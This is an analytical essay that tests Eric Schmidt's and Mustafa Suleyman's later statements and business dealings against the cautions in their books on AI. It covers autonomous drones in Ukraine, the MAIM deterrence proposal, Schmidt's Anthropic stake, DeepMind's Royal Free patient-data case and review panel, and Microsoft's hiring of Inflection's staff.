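A later statement by Schmidt is consistent with a caution in *Genesis* if he could believe and act on both, and contradicts it if he could not. Many pairs fall between these and are in tension, because acting on the later statement would make the caution harder to follow.

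### Four testable cautions

Some of the books' warnings are too general to test. For example, almost anything Schmidt said later would be compatible with the discussion of human dignity in *Genesis*. The warnings in the table are more specific.

| Caution | Book | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| AI may usurp human judgement | *Genesis* | Approving of weapons that decide whom to kill while nobody can stop them |
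| Fast military AI may tempt a rival to strike first, so states need accords | *The Age of AI* | Rejecting talks, or welcoming first strikes |
| People may accept the authority of machines they cannot understand | *Genesis* | Favouring government by AI |
| A few corporations may leave democratic governments "enfeebled" | *Genesis* | Asking governments to give way to those corporations |

Kissinger may have cared more about some of these cautions than Schmidt did, but Schmidt could have left out any he disagreed with or stated his disagreement.

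### Remarks from before publication

Some of Schmidt's best-known remarks about AI and war came before *Genesis*. In August 2024, he and Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the American military needed an overhaul to keep up with AI, Business Insider reported. At a conference in Saudi Arabia that October, Schmidt, who already had a drone company, called the world's tanks "largely useless." He recommended that America give away its stored tanks and "buy a drone instead," according to Business Insider.

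Press reports can make such remarks look newer than they are. DroneXL (2024) reported in December, a month after *Genesis* came out, that Schmidt had said the war in Ukraine turned him into a "licensed arms dealer". The article drew on a Stanford lecture and later interviews. The lecture was probably the one in Hindustan Times' *Why is Google losing the AI-race?*, which describes a video that surfaced in August, before the book came out.

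Schmidt's remarks from before publication do not contradict the book. Someone can prefer drones to tanks and still want people to control the drones, although the advice to buy drones plainly suited Schmidt's business. The remarks also cannot show that he abandoned a caution after publishing it, because they came first. If one of them did contradict the book, he would find that harder to explain than a later change of mind, because he would have held both views while finishing it.

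### Human control over lethal decisions

In a 2026 interview with Gardels in *AI & Drones*, Schmidt said that people would keep the central role in life-and-death decisions, but he then described a weaker kind of control than this suggests. He expects soldiers to be "on the loop", supervising many weapons and intervening when something looks wrong, rather than "in the loop", approving every shot. He compared this with the way commanders have always delegated decisions to lower ranks.

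One of the two reasons he gave for expecting the change is jamming. When the enemy cuts the link between a drone and its operator, the drone either becomes useless or finishes the attack alone, and he thinks every serious military will choose the second option.

But a soldier can supervise a drone only while she has a link to it. Schmidt justifies autonomy by pointing to situations where that link is lost, and in those situations nobody is on the loop either. According to Главком's *Ексголова Google розкрив головну зброю майбутніх війн*, a Ukrainian report, his company's Hornet strike drone can lock on to a target from 300 to 500 metres away and dive at it after losing contact with its operator. At 100 kilometres an hour, nobody could call off the drone during the 11 to 18 seconds of its dive.

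If a soldier chose the target before the link failed, a person still made the decision to kill. Some of the work in Ukraine may remove people from that decision. Главком also quotes the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov as saying that his ministry was working with Palantir, SpaceX and Schmidt's company on drones that would find and destroy targets without human involvement. This is Fedorov's description, not Schmidt's, and the Pentagon has never described the company's weapons as that autonomous.

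Schmidt's other reason is what he calls the "asymmetry of restraint". A side whose drones need permission for every shot may lose to a side whose drones do not. He compares this with poison gas in the First World War, which both sides used once one had started, and he doubts that democracies could hold back for long. He presents the argument as a warning, but it also benefits a company that makes autonomous weapons.

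His example is less discouraging than he suggests, because it shows that states can sometimes recover restraint after losing it. Governments banned the use of poison gas in war in 1925, and the main armies in Europe did not use it against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War, though they had large stocks. Fear of retaliation was probably part of the reason.

Schmidt's statements about drones are in tension with *Genesis*. They would contradict it if he defended drones that choose human targets while nobody can intervene, but he does not defend such drones in the interview.

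A change of view explains the tension just as well as self-interest does. In 2019, Schmidt wanted the commission's staff to always say that people would supervise AI. He told Gardels that his trips to Ukraine had since changed his mind about almost everything he thought he knew about how wars are fought. Those trips also led him into the drone business, so it is impossible to tell from the timing whether the experience or the financial interest changed his view. Fedorov wanted similar weapons to defend his country, which shows that someone can reach this view without Schmidt's investments.

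Schmidt has remained fully cautious about nuclear weapons. He thinks people must always stay in the loop, because a mistake could end civilisation and speed matters least there. He gave the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose early-warning system reported five American missiles in September 1983. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve hundreds and reported a malfunction. He was right, as sunlight on clouds had caused the false alarm. Schmidt fears that an AI built for speed might not have made the same judgement.

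### Warnings about the war in Ukraine

Schmidt's recent warnings about Ukraine are consistent with his books, but they also come close to arguing for buying what he sells. In a May 2025 conversation (Milken Institute, 2025), he said Ukraine aimed to build 10 million drones that year, mostly simple models that a pilot steers through a camera. A year later, he told Gardels that Russia was aiming for 1,000 Shahed attack drones a day, while Lockheed Martin had made 600 Patriot interceptors the previous year. Even if every interceptor hit a Shahed, a year's output would last less than a day. He concluded that the United States should invest in cheaper weapons it can make in large numbers.

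The argument is reasonable, and anyone can check the production figures. Schmidt's financial interest matters more when he chooses the remedy. A buyer persuaded by his figures still has to ask whether his company's interceptors work better than a competitor's, or better than jamming or guns.

In September 2026, Schmidt wrote in *The Washington Post* that he had left Ukraine more worried than at any time since the first days of the invasion (Golovan, 2026, *Πρώην CEO της Google*). Andronic (2026), in *Eric Schmidt, fostul CEO Google, avertisment sumbru*, describes his interview that month with the journalist Richard Engel. Schmidt said that Russia was fitting Shaheds with small jet engines, bought from China for about $5,000 each, and that, according to reports, up to 80,000 of these drones were expected by December. They fly too fast for the interceptors Ukraine now uses.

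Schmidt's claim that jet-powered Shaheds outrun the present interceptors is to some extent against his interest, because his company supplies interceptors to Ukraine. But it also implies that governments will soon need new interceptors, which his company could develop. A competitor's engineers or the Ukrainian air force could say whether the claim is true.

### Deterrence through sabotage

Less than four years after *The Age of AI* warned about the temptation to strike first, Schmidt helped propose a strategy that relies on that temptation.

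In March 2025, Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). If a state makes an aggressive attempt to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, using anything from secret cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. States that expect this should decide not to try. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed.

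Suppose a government values a successful project at 100 and a failed one at −30, and expects a 60% chance of success without interference. The project is worth 48 on average (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 30), so the government goes ahead. If rivals would wreck four out of five projects that would otherwise succeed, the chance of success falls to 12% and the average value to about −14, so the government would do better not to start.

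The proposal is therefore also an argument against one state spending heavily on a crash programme to build superintelligence first, because that would invite sabotage. The other two parts of the strategy are to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors and to strengthen the state's own economy and military with AI.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising because it would slow both sides down instead of encouraging them to race. But the paper expects deterrence only to delay advanced AI, and warns that it could lead to military escalation. If AI projects became very hard to sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. In the example, if rivals could wreck only one project in five, the government would again expect to gain about 32, so its rivals would have to give up or threaten something worse.

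Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argued that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into a lasting advantage, so states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it. This prediction is the main point in dispute. If it is right, the strategy only makes an existing danger more predictable, but if it is wrong, the strategy could lead governments to see each other's data centres as legitimate targets.

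*Superintelligence Strategy* treats the temptation to strike early as a source of stability, whereas *The Age of AI* treated it as a danger. The two positions are in tension but not contradictory, since the threat of attack is supposed to make attacks unnecessary and states could still sign accords. Schmidt seems to have remained uneasy. In the 2026 interview, he said that the dangers America, China and Russia should be discussing include the possibility that data centres "might look like targets", and compared such talks to the nuclear powers' negotiations over limits during the Cold War.

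Self-interest explains this change poorly. Schmidt had invested in AI companies, and a strategy that exposes leading AI projects to sabotage threatens their value. The advice to strengthen the military with AI could serve his drone business, but he had been giving that advice since his time on the commission. A change of view better explains the part about sabotage, since his co-authors may have influenced him and AI had advanced a great deal since 2021.

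Schmidt's choice of subjects for negotiation deserves more suspicion. He told Gardels that rival states should talk about AI's effect on nuclear deterrence, but he proposed no similar limits on autonomous drones, which his company makes. The difference could have innocent reasons, since nuclear war is far more destructive and inspectors could count missile silos more easily than cheap drones. Proposing a drone treaty would be good evidence that he still supports the accords he called for in 2021, because such a treaty could cost him money.

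### Machines that nobody understands

In February 2025, Schmidt discussed *Genesis* on the American radio programme *Morning Edition*, and his comments were consistent with the book. He worried that people might turn AI into a religion or fight a war against it, according to Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025). He also considered whether an AI could serve as a philosopher king, a wise ruler with absolute power. He asked who would write its constitution, predicted that people would revolt against a perfect computer that told them what to do, and said he preferred democracy.

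His tone was different when he addressed graduates at the University of Arizona in May 2026. According to Thubron's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt's AI-heavy graduation speech goes badly*, he called their fears about AI "rational" and admitted that the technology he had helped to build had isolated people and "degraded the public square". But he also told them not to ask which seat if they were offered one on a rocket ship, and they booed.

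Taken literally, Schmidt's advice to get on without asking questions conflicts with the warnings in Genesis about unexplained authority. But he was mostly talking about careers, and he also urged the students to help shape AI. The tension is mild, and the occasion explains most of it, since graduation speakers usually try to be encouraging.

He sounded more cautious about AI in the workplace that October. On a podcast, he described an executive who had made an AI version of himself to guide an employee and check her progress. Hindustan Times' *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt says AI could leave companies needing* reported that this worried Schmidt because it could feel abusive, though he accepted that it made decisions faster. In the same conversation, he recommended AI assistants that watch what is happening across a company and alert its chief executive, which might feel much the same to an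 employee.

Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, went further in November 2026, writing that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI and criticising as "lazy" the idea that superintelligence is inevitable, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. Schmidt, who prefers democracy to a machine ruler, agrees with Wang on human control but is less inclined to describe the technology as a choice. He had told the graduates, "Whatever path you choose, AI will become part of how work is done," according to *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks* (Fore, 2026). That prediction is about ordinary AI, not superintelligence, so it doesn't contradict Wang, but it resembles the claims of inevitability that critics found in *The Age of AI*.

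### Corporate power, electricity and Europe's rules

In the February 2025 interview, Schmidt also echoed the warning in *Genesis* about powerful corporations. Technology executives had just shared the stage with President Trump at his inauguration. Schmidt told Michigan Public that he was partly proud of his industry but worried about "a line that it's important business not cross". He wanted political leaders to run the country. He also said that AI companies were trying to maximise their revenue and could not settle moral questions for society. His remarks criticised people he called his friends.

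Two months later, on 9 April, he testified to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. He called the AI revolution "under-hyped" and said that data centres would need an additional 29 gigawatts of power by 2027 and 67 more by 2030, according to HackerNoon. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. Only very rich companies could build on that scale, so if the forecast is right, the result would be the concentration of power that *Genesis* warns about. The testimony is still consistent with the book, because he was predicting this growth rather than recommending it. It also suited him as an investor in AI, because AI companies need electricity to grow.

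His remarks about Europe are harder to reconcile with *Genesis*. On the October 2026 podcast, he said that the European Union was making rules that would prevent large AI start-ups from developing, according to a summary by Internetua, a Ukrainian news site. He also blamed a shortage of venture capital, strict labour laws and expensive electricity. The EU is one of the few institutions strong enough to restrain the companies the book names, so opposing its rules is in tension with wanting such institutions. The two positions would be consistent if he favoured different but equally strict rules.

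Schmidt was already criticising Europe's draft AI law in 2021, and nothing suggests that he has changed his mind since. He also has a financial interest in how Europe regulates AI, as The Straits Times' *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt’s 1% Anthropic stake* lists the French company Mistral AI among his investments. Either that interest or his long-held opinion would lead him to criticise European regulation.

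### Whether AI is a bubble

Schmidt has argued since at least December 2025 that AI is not a financial bubble. 王 reports in *前Google執行長：AI不是泡沫、反被低估！* that he told a Harvard audience that people underestimated AI, because its greatest value would come from automating dull but expensive work such as billing, accounting and stock control. The economist Ruchir Sharma said that same week that AI showed all four classic signs of a bubble.

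Schmidt repeated his view on the podcast in October 2026, this time citing the rapid growth of Anthropic's revenue as evidence. Internetua reports that he said this growth was twice Google's past records.

Schmidt reportedly owns about 1% of Anthropic. The Straits Times, citing unnamed sources, said he invested tens of millions of dollars in 2021, though he may have sold some of his stake since. A 1% stake would be worth nearly $10 billion at the company's latest private valuation of $965 billion, and about $20 billion if Anthropic went public at $2 trillion. Anthropic planned to start marketing the public offering in November. Schmidt and the company declined to comment.

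Schmidt's claim is consistent with both books, which describe AI as a historic change, so a critic cannot accuse him of hypocrisy here. But the conflict of interest is as clear as any in his record. The revenue figures are evidence that customers want the product, and anyone can check them once Anthropic publishes its accounts. They do not settle whether there is a bubble, because that depends on the price investors pay, and a company can double its sales while its shares are worth half of what investors paid for them.

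Sam Altman and Bill Gates have warned that parts of the AI market resemble the internet boom of the 1990s. Altman's company benefits from high valuations, so his warning goes against his own interest and deserves more weight than Schmidt's reassurance. Schmidt does acknowledge limits to AI, though. On the podcast, he said that a model trained on all the mathematics published up to 1902 could not discover general relativity by itself.

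### Talking about the negatives

Schmidt complained about the industry's poor marketing just after the American elections of November 2026, which had shown how unpopular data centres were. "We talk about all the negatives without talking the positives," he added. Eric Hal Schwartz, who reported the remarks for TechRadar, replied that millions of people had used AI and could appreciate its benefits while still being unhappy about it.

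The complaint does not contradict any of the four cautions, and *Genesis* is hopeful about some uses of AI. But the complaint is in tension with writing the books at all, since the books are among the negative messages the public has heard from his industry. Schmidt may have concluded that the warnings had served their purpose and that fear had become the greater problem. He also had more to lose from public hostility by then, with Anthropic about to sell its shares. His timing fits both explanations, and he had not withdrawn any of the warnings.

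## Suleyman's record at DeepMind

Readers can compare Schmidt's books with what he did afterwards. For Suleyman, they can also look at his record before *The Coming Wave*, because at DeepMind he faced some of the problems the book discusses, including how outsiders can check a technology company and whether a company can restrain itself. Critics cite his handling of hospital records and his treatment of staff, while his defenders can point to his attempts to put DeepMind under outside supervision.

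### The Royal Free agreement

In July 2015, doctors from the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs three London hospitals, asked DeepMind for help with software. Suleyman led DeepMind's work on health. The project concerned acute kidney injury, sudden kidney damage that affects 13–18% of people admitted to hospital and has few early symptoms. A blood test can reveal it, but busy doctors may not see the result for hours. DeepMind built an app called Streams that sent alerts to doctors' phones. A standard NHS formula generated the alerts, so the app used no AI.

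The trust signed an information sharing agreement with Google UK on 29 September 2015. In October it sent DeepMind identifiable medical records of about 1.6 million people, according to the Court of Appeal's *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (2024). Among them were people who had attended the trust's hospitals or had blood tested by its laboratories in the previous five years. A live feed then added new records. Nobody told the patients or asked for their consent. *Private by default*, a legal paper on the use of patient data, quotes the journalist Hal Hodson, who reported that the data would include information about people with HIV and details of drug overdoses and abortions.

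The agreement allowed much more than a kidney app. In *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, Powles and Hodson (2017) point out that the agreement let Google build tools for "a range of diagnoses and organ systems" and did not forbid using AI on the data. In October 2015, Google and DeepMind applied for ethical approval to use machine learning to predict kidney injury and other deterioration in patients. They received approval in November but say they did not pursue the project.

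The public learned about the arrangement in stages.

| Event | Date | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| The trust and Google sign the agreement | September 2015 | April 2016 |
| The trust transfers the records | October 2015 | April 2016 |
| DeepMind and the trust plan a wider five-year collaboration | January 2016 | June 2016 |
| DeepMind announces Streams, without mentioning how many records it holds | February 2016 | February 2016 |

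Hodson revealed the size of the transfer in *New Scientist*, and a freedom of information request uncovered the wider plan. DeepMind had not volunteered either piece of information. It signed a new, clearer agreement with the trust in November 2016, and the trust's doctors began using Streams the following February.

### The critics and DeepMind's reply

Hodson and Julia Powles, a legal researcher at Cambridge, published their paper in March 2017. Their main objection concerns the British rules on "direct care", which assume that when a surgeon passes a patient to a nurse, the patient consents to the nurse seeing the records. DeepMind and the trust relied on the same assumption for everyone in the data. But the trust said that kidney injury affected about one in six of its in-patients, and the records also covered people who had never had the relevant blood test, had left the hospital years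 earlier or had died. Powles and Hodson argue that if DeepMind could hold all these records in case somebody needed Streams one day, it could hold every NHS patient's records for the same reason.

They also found that neither party had consulted the data protection regulator, the health research authority or the medical devices regulator before the transfer. The only outside check was a form on which DeepMind assessed its own computer security. The parties assessed the effect on privacy, but they started after the trust had signed the agreement and ignored the patients whom Streams would never help.

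Some of the criticism concerns Suleyman personally. While Google and the trust insisted that the data was for a kidney app, he was giving talks about a "truly digital NHS" built around a single central record for each patient. In September 2016, he told an audience that DeepMind was looking at how to use its technologies to "radically transform the NHS". These speeches show that he saw Streams as the start of something much larger, which patients would have wanted to know before the trust handed over their records. The speeches are not evidence that DeepMind misused any records, and Powles and Hodson do not claim that it did.

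DeepMind complained to the journal in July 2017. According to Kun, the journal's editor, the complaint came from the team of Dominic King, a doctor at DeepMind Health, and listed 47 numbered objections, the last ten about the journal's own guidelines. King's team said that the paper dealt with an agreement DeepMind had already replaced, and that the regulator had since disagreed with part of the paper.

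The disagreement was about DeepMind's legal status. Under British law, a data controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a data processor only follows the controller's instructions. Powles and Hodson thought DeepMind had so much freedom that it was arguably a joint controller. The regulator treated it as a processor, and Powles and Hodson replied that the regulator had simply accepted DeepMind's description of itself.

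### The regulator's finding

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, announced its decision on 3 July 2017. ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) states that the trust failed to comply with the Data Protection Act when it gave DeepMind the records, partly because it had not adequately informed patients about the test. The trust had to sign an undertaking to change its practices, and the official record, ICO's *Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust* (2017), names only the trust as a party. Among other things, the trust had to establish a proper legal basis for future use of the data, according to ICO's *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019).

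The regulator's finding was against the trust, because the trust was the controller, so a critic who says that it found DeepMind guilty of breaking the law is wrong. But DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and its rules on patient data, and had thought of its work as technology for clinicians instead of something that should answer to patients and the public. "We got that wrong and we need to do better," it said.

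In May 2018, a law firm hired by the trust concluded that the trust's use of Streams was lawful and that it had not breached its duty of confidence to patients. But the National Data Guardian, who advises the NHS on confidentiality, did not accept that testing the app counted as direct care.

The case counts against Suleyman's judgement about oversight, because he was in charge of a project in which DeepMind collected extremely sensitive data before speaking to most of the regulators. DeepMind did learn from it. In its next projects with London hospitals, DeepMind obtained research approval before starting work, the hospitals anonymised the data before sending it, and everyone involved said clearly how much data there was and what it was for. When Suleyman later wrote that developers should admit their failures openly, he had some experience of doing so, though DeepMind's admission came after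 journalists and a regulator had exposed the failure.

### Prismall v Google

Andrew Prismall, a patient at the Royal Free Hospital, first sued under data protection law but dropped the case after the Supreme Court rejected a similar claim against Google on behalf of iPhone users. He then sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information, on behalf of all 1.6 million people. The High Court struck out his claim in May 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal in December 2024.

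Prismall lost because he had brought a representative action. Everyone in such an action must have the same interest in the claim, so he had to show that even the person with the weakest case could win. The judges imagined a patient who had gone to hospital with a suspected broken leg, learned that it was only bruised, and described the whole visit on social media. She could hardly expect the hospital's record of the visit to be private, so she might lose, and Prismall therefore could not sue for everybody.

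The judges stressed that they were not deciding whether individual patients had valid claims. Both sides accepted that patients might have sued successfully on their own, unless they had waited too long. Google and DeepMind therefore won without any court holding that the transfer was lawful. *End of the road for representative information law claims* (5 Essex Chambers, 2025) argues that the ruling probably ends this type of action over personal data, which leaves patients with the expensive option of suing one by one.

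The court also criticised Google, whose lawyers had supported their argument with newspaper interviews in which Prismall and another patient had discussed their treatment to help other people. The judges called this "not an attractive" argument, given that Google had taken large quantities of patient data for its own commercial purposes without the patients' knowledge. The remark is serious, but the case never reached a trial, so no witness had faced questions about it. The court did not settle how much of the data DeepMind had used for testing. Google's witness said it was the records of 200 to 300 patients, while Prismall's lawyer relied on a letter from the ICO to argue that it was all 1.6 million.

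### The independent review panel

When DeepMind announced its health unit in February 2016, it also announced a panel of outsiders to scrutinise the unit. New Scientist had not yet published its investigation, so Suleyman deserves credit for inviting criticism before a scandal forced him to. But the trust had transferred the records four months earlier, so the panel could not advise DeepMind on whether to accept them.

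DeepMind Health's Independent Review Panel had nine members, including its chair, the former MP Julian Huppert, and the editor of a medical journal. They signed no secrecy agreements and could speak to the press whenever they liked. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year to hire any experts they chose, and their only duty was to publish an annual report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017). Suleyman wrote in the first report that he had not known any of them before their appointment and had wanted people who would "yell at us". Huppert knew of no other company with a similar panel.

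The first report, in July 2017, was fairly favourable. The panel's lawyer found that DeepMind had acted only as a data processor and found no evidence that it had breached confidence or its agreement with the trust. Security experts found 11 weaknesses in its systems, ten minor and one of medium severity. The reviewers criticised the original agreement as unclear. According to Digital Health News' *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception* (2017), they also warned that public suspicion of Google could delay or undermine useful work, even though, as far as they could tell, DeepMind did not share patient data with Google. In *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, Suleyman and King (2017) thanked the reviewers for their honesty.

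The second report was tougher on who controlled DeepMind. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) asked what would happen if Alphabet, Google's parent company, told DeepMind Health to break a promise, or if a new chief executive wanted to. The law would still apply, but many of the promises went beyond it. The reviewers therefore recommended that DeepMind find ways to make its commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owner. They also wanted it to explain how it intended to make money and exactly what it meant by promising that patient data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services". A breast cancer project was already due to use Google's cloud, which some people might see as breaking that promise.

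The same report shows how much the panel depended on DeepMind. Members had proposed that they each be paid £6,157 a year, because they did not think unpaid work was sustainable as the job grew. They also agreed to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. As DeepMind's head of applied AI, Suleyman would have made the final decision on each new member, and so on who scrutinised his own division.

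King replied in June 2018 that the panel's "robust challenges make us better" (King, 2018, *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*). That November, DeepMind announced that its health team would move to Google. BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data* cites a person close to the situation who said the panel would close. The stated reason was that the panel had overseen a British company, and the team was about to join a global one.

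According to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, members had already questioned their access to information, the power of their recommendations and DeepMind's ability to stay independent of Google. The complaint about access conflicts with the first report, in which Huppert described "almost unfettered access", though it may have arisen later.

The panel could investigate and publish, but it could not block a project or stop the move to Google. Its members had warned that DeepMind's owner might override DeepMind's promises, and the owner then absorbed the unit they were overseeing. The episode supports Suleyman's later argument for government-mandated audits, because a company can close a voluntary panel that becomes inconvenient. It also reflects badly on him, because he helped design a panel that was so easy to close.

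### Attempts to gain independence from Google

DeepMind's founders also tried to limit Google's power over the company as a whole. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but the companies never publicly named its members.

In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman describes a more ambitious plan to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company". An independent board of trustees would have overseen its social purpose, alongside the directors who ran the business. He and his colleagues negotiated with Google for years without success.

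*The Wall Street Journal* gave a similar account in May 2021, more than two years before the book came out. It reported that DeepMind had told its staff the previous month that the talks were over. The founders had considered the kind of legal structure non-profit organisations use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with the talks, some of whom may have shared the founders' view, but its report makes it unlikely that Suleyman invented the story for his book. He had left DeepMind before the talks ended, so their failure was not his alone.

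The negotiations over DeepMind's independence count against the hype charge because they took place in private over several years, so they were probably not meant to impress customers. They are weaker evidence that Suleyman was selfless. Trustees would have limited the founders' power, but independence would also have freed them from Google's managers while Google presumably kept paying for their research. Google had an ordinary reason to refuse, since it had bought DeepMind and was covering its costs.

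Whatever the founders' motives, the outcome supports Suleyman's claim that voluntary restraint is weak. Even with a good bargaining position, they could not get their owner to accept permanent limits. Google's own attempt at voluntary oversight also failed in spring 2019, when it cancelled an outside advisory council on AI about a week after announcing it, following employee protests over one of its members. However, these examples all involve one corporate group, and they do not show that government licences would work better.

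### Complaints about his treatment of staff

In August 2019, Bloomberg reported that Suleyman was on leave from DeepMind. DeepMind confirmed this and said he was taking time out after ten hectic years. That December, he announced that he was moving to Google, where he became a vice-president working on AI products and policy.

*The Wall Street Journal* gave a fuller explanation in January 2021. It reported that DeepMind had hired an outside lawyer to investigate complaints about Suleyman's management, including allegations that he had bullied staff, and that the company had taken away most of his management duties in late 2019. Google and DeepMind told the newspaper that he had received training after the investigation and was not managing large teams. Suleyman said he accepted feedback that he had driven people too hard and that his management style had at times not been constructive. He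 apologised without reservation to those affected.

The companies or Suleyman himself confirmed the leave, the investigation, the move to Google and the apology. The details of the complaints come from press reports, and neither company published the lawyer's findings. In his apology, Suleyman admitted to harsh management but did not say he accepted every allegation.

The complaints are relevant to whether he should run a laboratory. Employees who fear their manager may hesitate to tell him about a safety problem, so a reader may reasonably doubt that he was good at creating the open culture his book recommends. But the reported complaints were about how he treated people, not about dishonesty or the safety of DeepMind's systems. They give readers almost no reason to change their estimate of what a small group could do with a local laboratory.

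## Suleyman's move from Inflection to Microsoft

Suleyman spent years at DeepMind trying to win some independence from Google, and later co-founded Inflection. In *The Coming Wave*, he warned readers about concentrated power. About six months after the book came out, he left Inflection for Microsoft, one of the largest technology companies in the world. Microsoft announced on 19 March 2024 that it had hired him and his co-founder Karén Simonyan, and most of Inflection's staff went with them.

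### Inflection when the book appeared

Suleyman, Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022 as an "AI-first consumer products company", according to *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. Its free assistant, Pi, came out in May 2023. Inflection designed Pi as a companion that could teach, coach or listen, and promoted its emotional intelligence as well as its knowledge.

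Inflection was a public benefit corporation. In Delaware, where many American start-ups register, the directors of such a corporation must balance profit against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so enforcement depends on who they are.

Inflection AI announced that its $1.3 billion round of June 2023, led by Microsoft, Nvidia, Hoffman, Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt, brought its total funding to $1.525 billion. An unnamed source valued the company at $4 billion, according to Deccan Herald's *Inflection AI raises $1.3 billion from Reid Hoffman, Bill Gates and Nvidia*. DailyAI's *Inflection AI raises $1.3 billion just 2 months after releasing its chatbot* (2023) cites a Reuters report that the round included cloud credit as well as cash. Nvidia was also a supplier, and Inflection's planned cluster of 22,000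 Nvidia chips would have been larger than Meta's, which had 16,000, according to VentureBeat's *Inflection AI sets off fireworks with $1.3 billion funding*.

Suleyman said at the time that Inflection was still "entirely independent" and could work with anyone. That may have been true contractually, but Microsoft was a leading investor, and by the following March it was also lending Inflection money.

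Inflection made voluntary commitments at the White House, including to test models before release and protect them from theft. Microsoft had made the same commitments, so Suleyman did not escape them by moving there.

### How the deal worked

Microsoft and Inflection drew up a letter of intent dated 1 March 2024 and announced a set of agreements less than three weeks later, but Microsoft did not buy the company. The CMA describes what each agreement did but redacts the prices. The sums in the table come from Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff*, which cites Bloomberg and The Information.

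| Agreement | What it did | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| Job offers | Brought almost all of Inflection's team to Microsoft | Not public |
| Licence | Let Microsoft use Inflection's technology, while Inflection could still license it to others | $620 million |
| Waiver | Stopped Inflection and its shareholders from suing over the hiring | $30 million |
| Line of credit | Let Inflection borrow more from Microsoft, with fewer limits on spending it | Not public |
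| Transition services | Gave Inflection technical help from its former staff | Not public |

Inflection had about 70 employees, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024). A company usually has little say when a competitor hires its staff, but Microsoft made its job offers only after Inflection and its shareholders had agreed to the waiver. The shareholders also received money for the departure.

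Hu and Varghese, in *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents*, cite an unnamed source who said Inflection used the licence fee to pay Greylock, Dragoneer and some other investors 1.5 times what they had invested. The $620 million fee could not have paid every investor at that rate, because it would have covered only about $413 million of investment, little more than a quarter of what Inflection had raised. Hoffman promised all the investors a "good outcome", while McKay, in *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech*, described the return as modest.

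Hoffman had an unusually clear conflict of interest because he had ties to both sides of the deal. He sat on Microsoft's board, had co-founded Inflection and was a partner at Greylock, an Inflection investor that got paid.

Inflection continued as a separate company under a new chief executive, Sean White. According to Verdict, it shifted its focus from the public to business customers and tried to offload some of its computing power. It kept Pi running, but in August 2024 it announced a limit on how many messages free users could send, to reduce the strain on its chips.

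### Why the CMA treated the hiring as a merger

British merger law applies when two "enterprises" come under common control. An enterprise means the activities of a business, or part of them, so a company that only buys equipment or recruits staff has not acquired one. Microsoft argued that it had only recruited staff, because each employee had resigned and accepted an offer individually, no offer depended on anyone else accepting, and Inflection still owned Pi and its technology.

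The CMA asked whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have by hiring engineers individually on the open market. It decided Microsoft had, because the team brought shared know-how and established projects, and could continue much of its earlier work. AI products go out of date quickly without people to develop them, so the CMA considered the development team to be the core of the business. It would have reached the same conclusion without the licence.

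The deal also had to meet a size threshold. Inflection's British revenue was too low, so the CMA used a different test, which requires the merged businesses to supply at least 25% of some product in the UK. Microsoft's Copilot and Inflection's Pi each had no more than 5% of British web visits to a selection of chatbots. The CMA reached a combined figure of 60–70% only by counting OpenAI's ChatGPT as Microsoft's, reasoning that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy through its investment.

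The CMA claimed the power to review the deal and cleared it on 4 September 2024. Pi ranked tenth of the 14 chatbots compared, and its share of visits was not growing, while many competitors were gaining users. Its underlying model did about as well as many rivals on standard tests. Competitors did not feel threatened by Pi's emotional intelligence and could have copied it. Two potential business customers did not think Inflection's technology stood out.

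Microsoft had a reason to understate Pi's strength, since a weak competitor is easier to absorb legally. But the web visits and the customers' answers, which did not depend on Microsoft's claims, also indicated that Pi was a weak competitor.

### The American inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating in 2024 whether Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid a merger review, according to Benton Institute's *FTC Opens Antitrust Probe of Microsoft AI Deal*. American companies must report acquisitions above a certain value to the government. Microsoft said in GeekWire's *Reports* that it was confident it had complied. Kiplinger's *Microsoft AI Startup Deal Investigated by FTC* explains that if the FTC disagreed, it could seek a fine or suspend the deal while it investigated.

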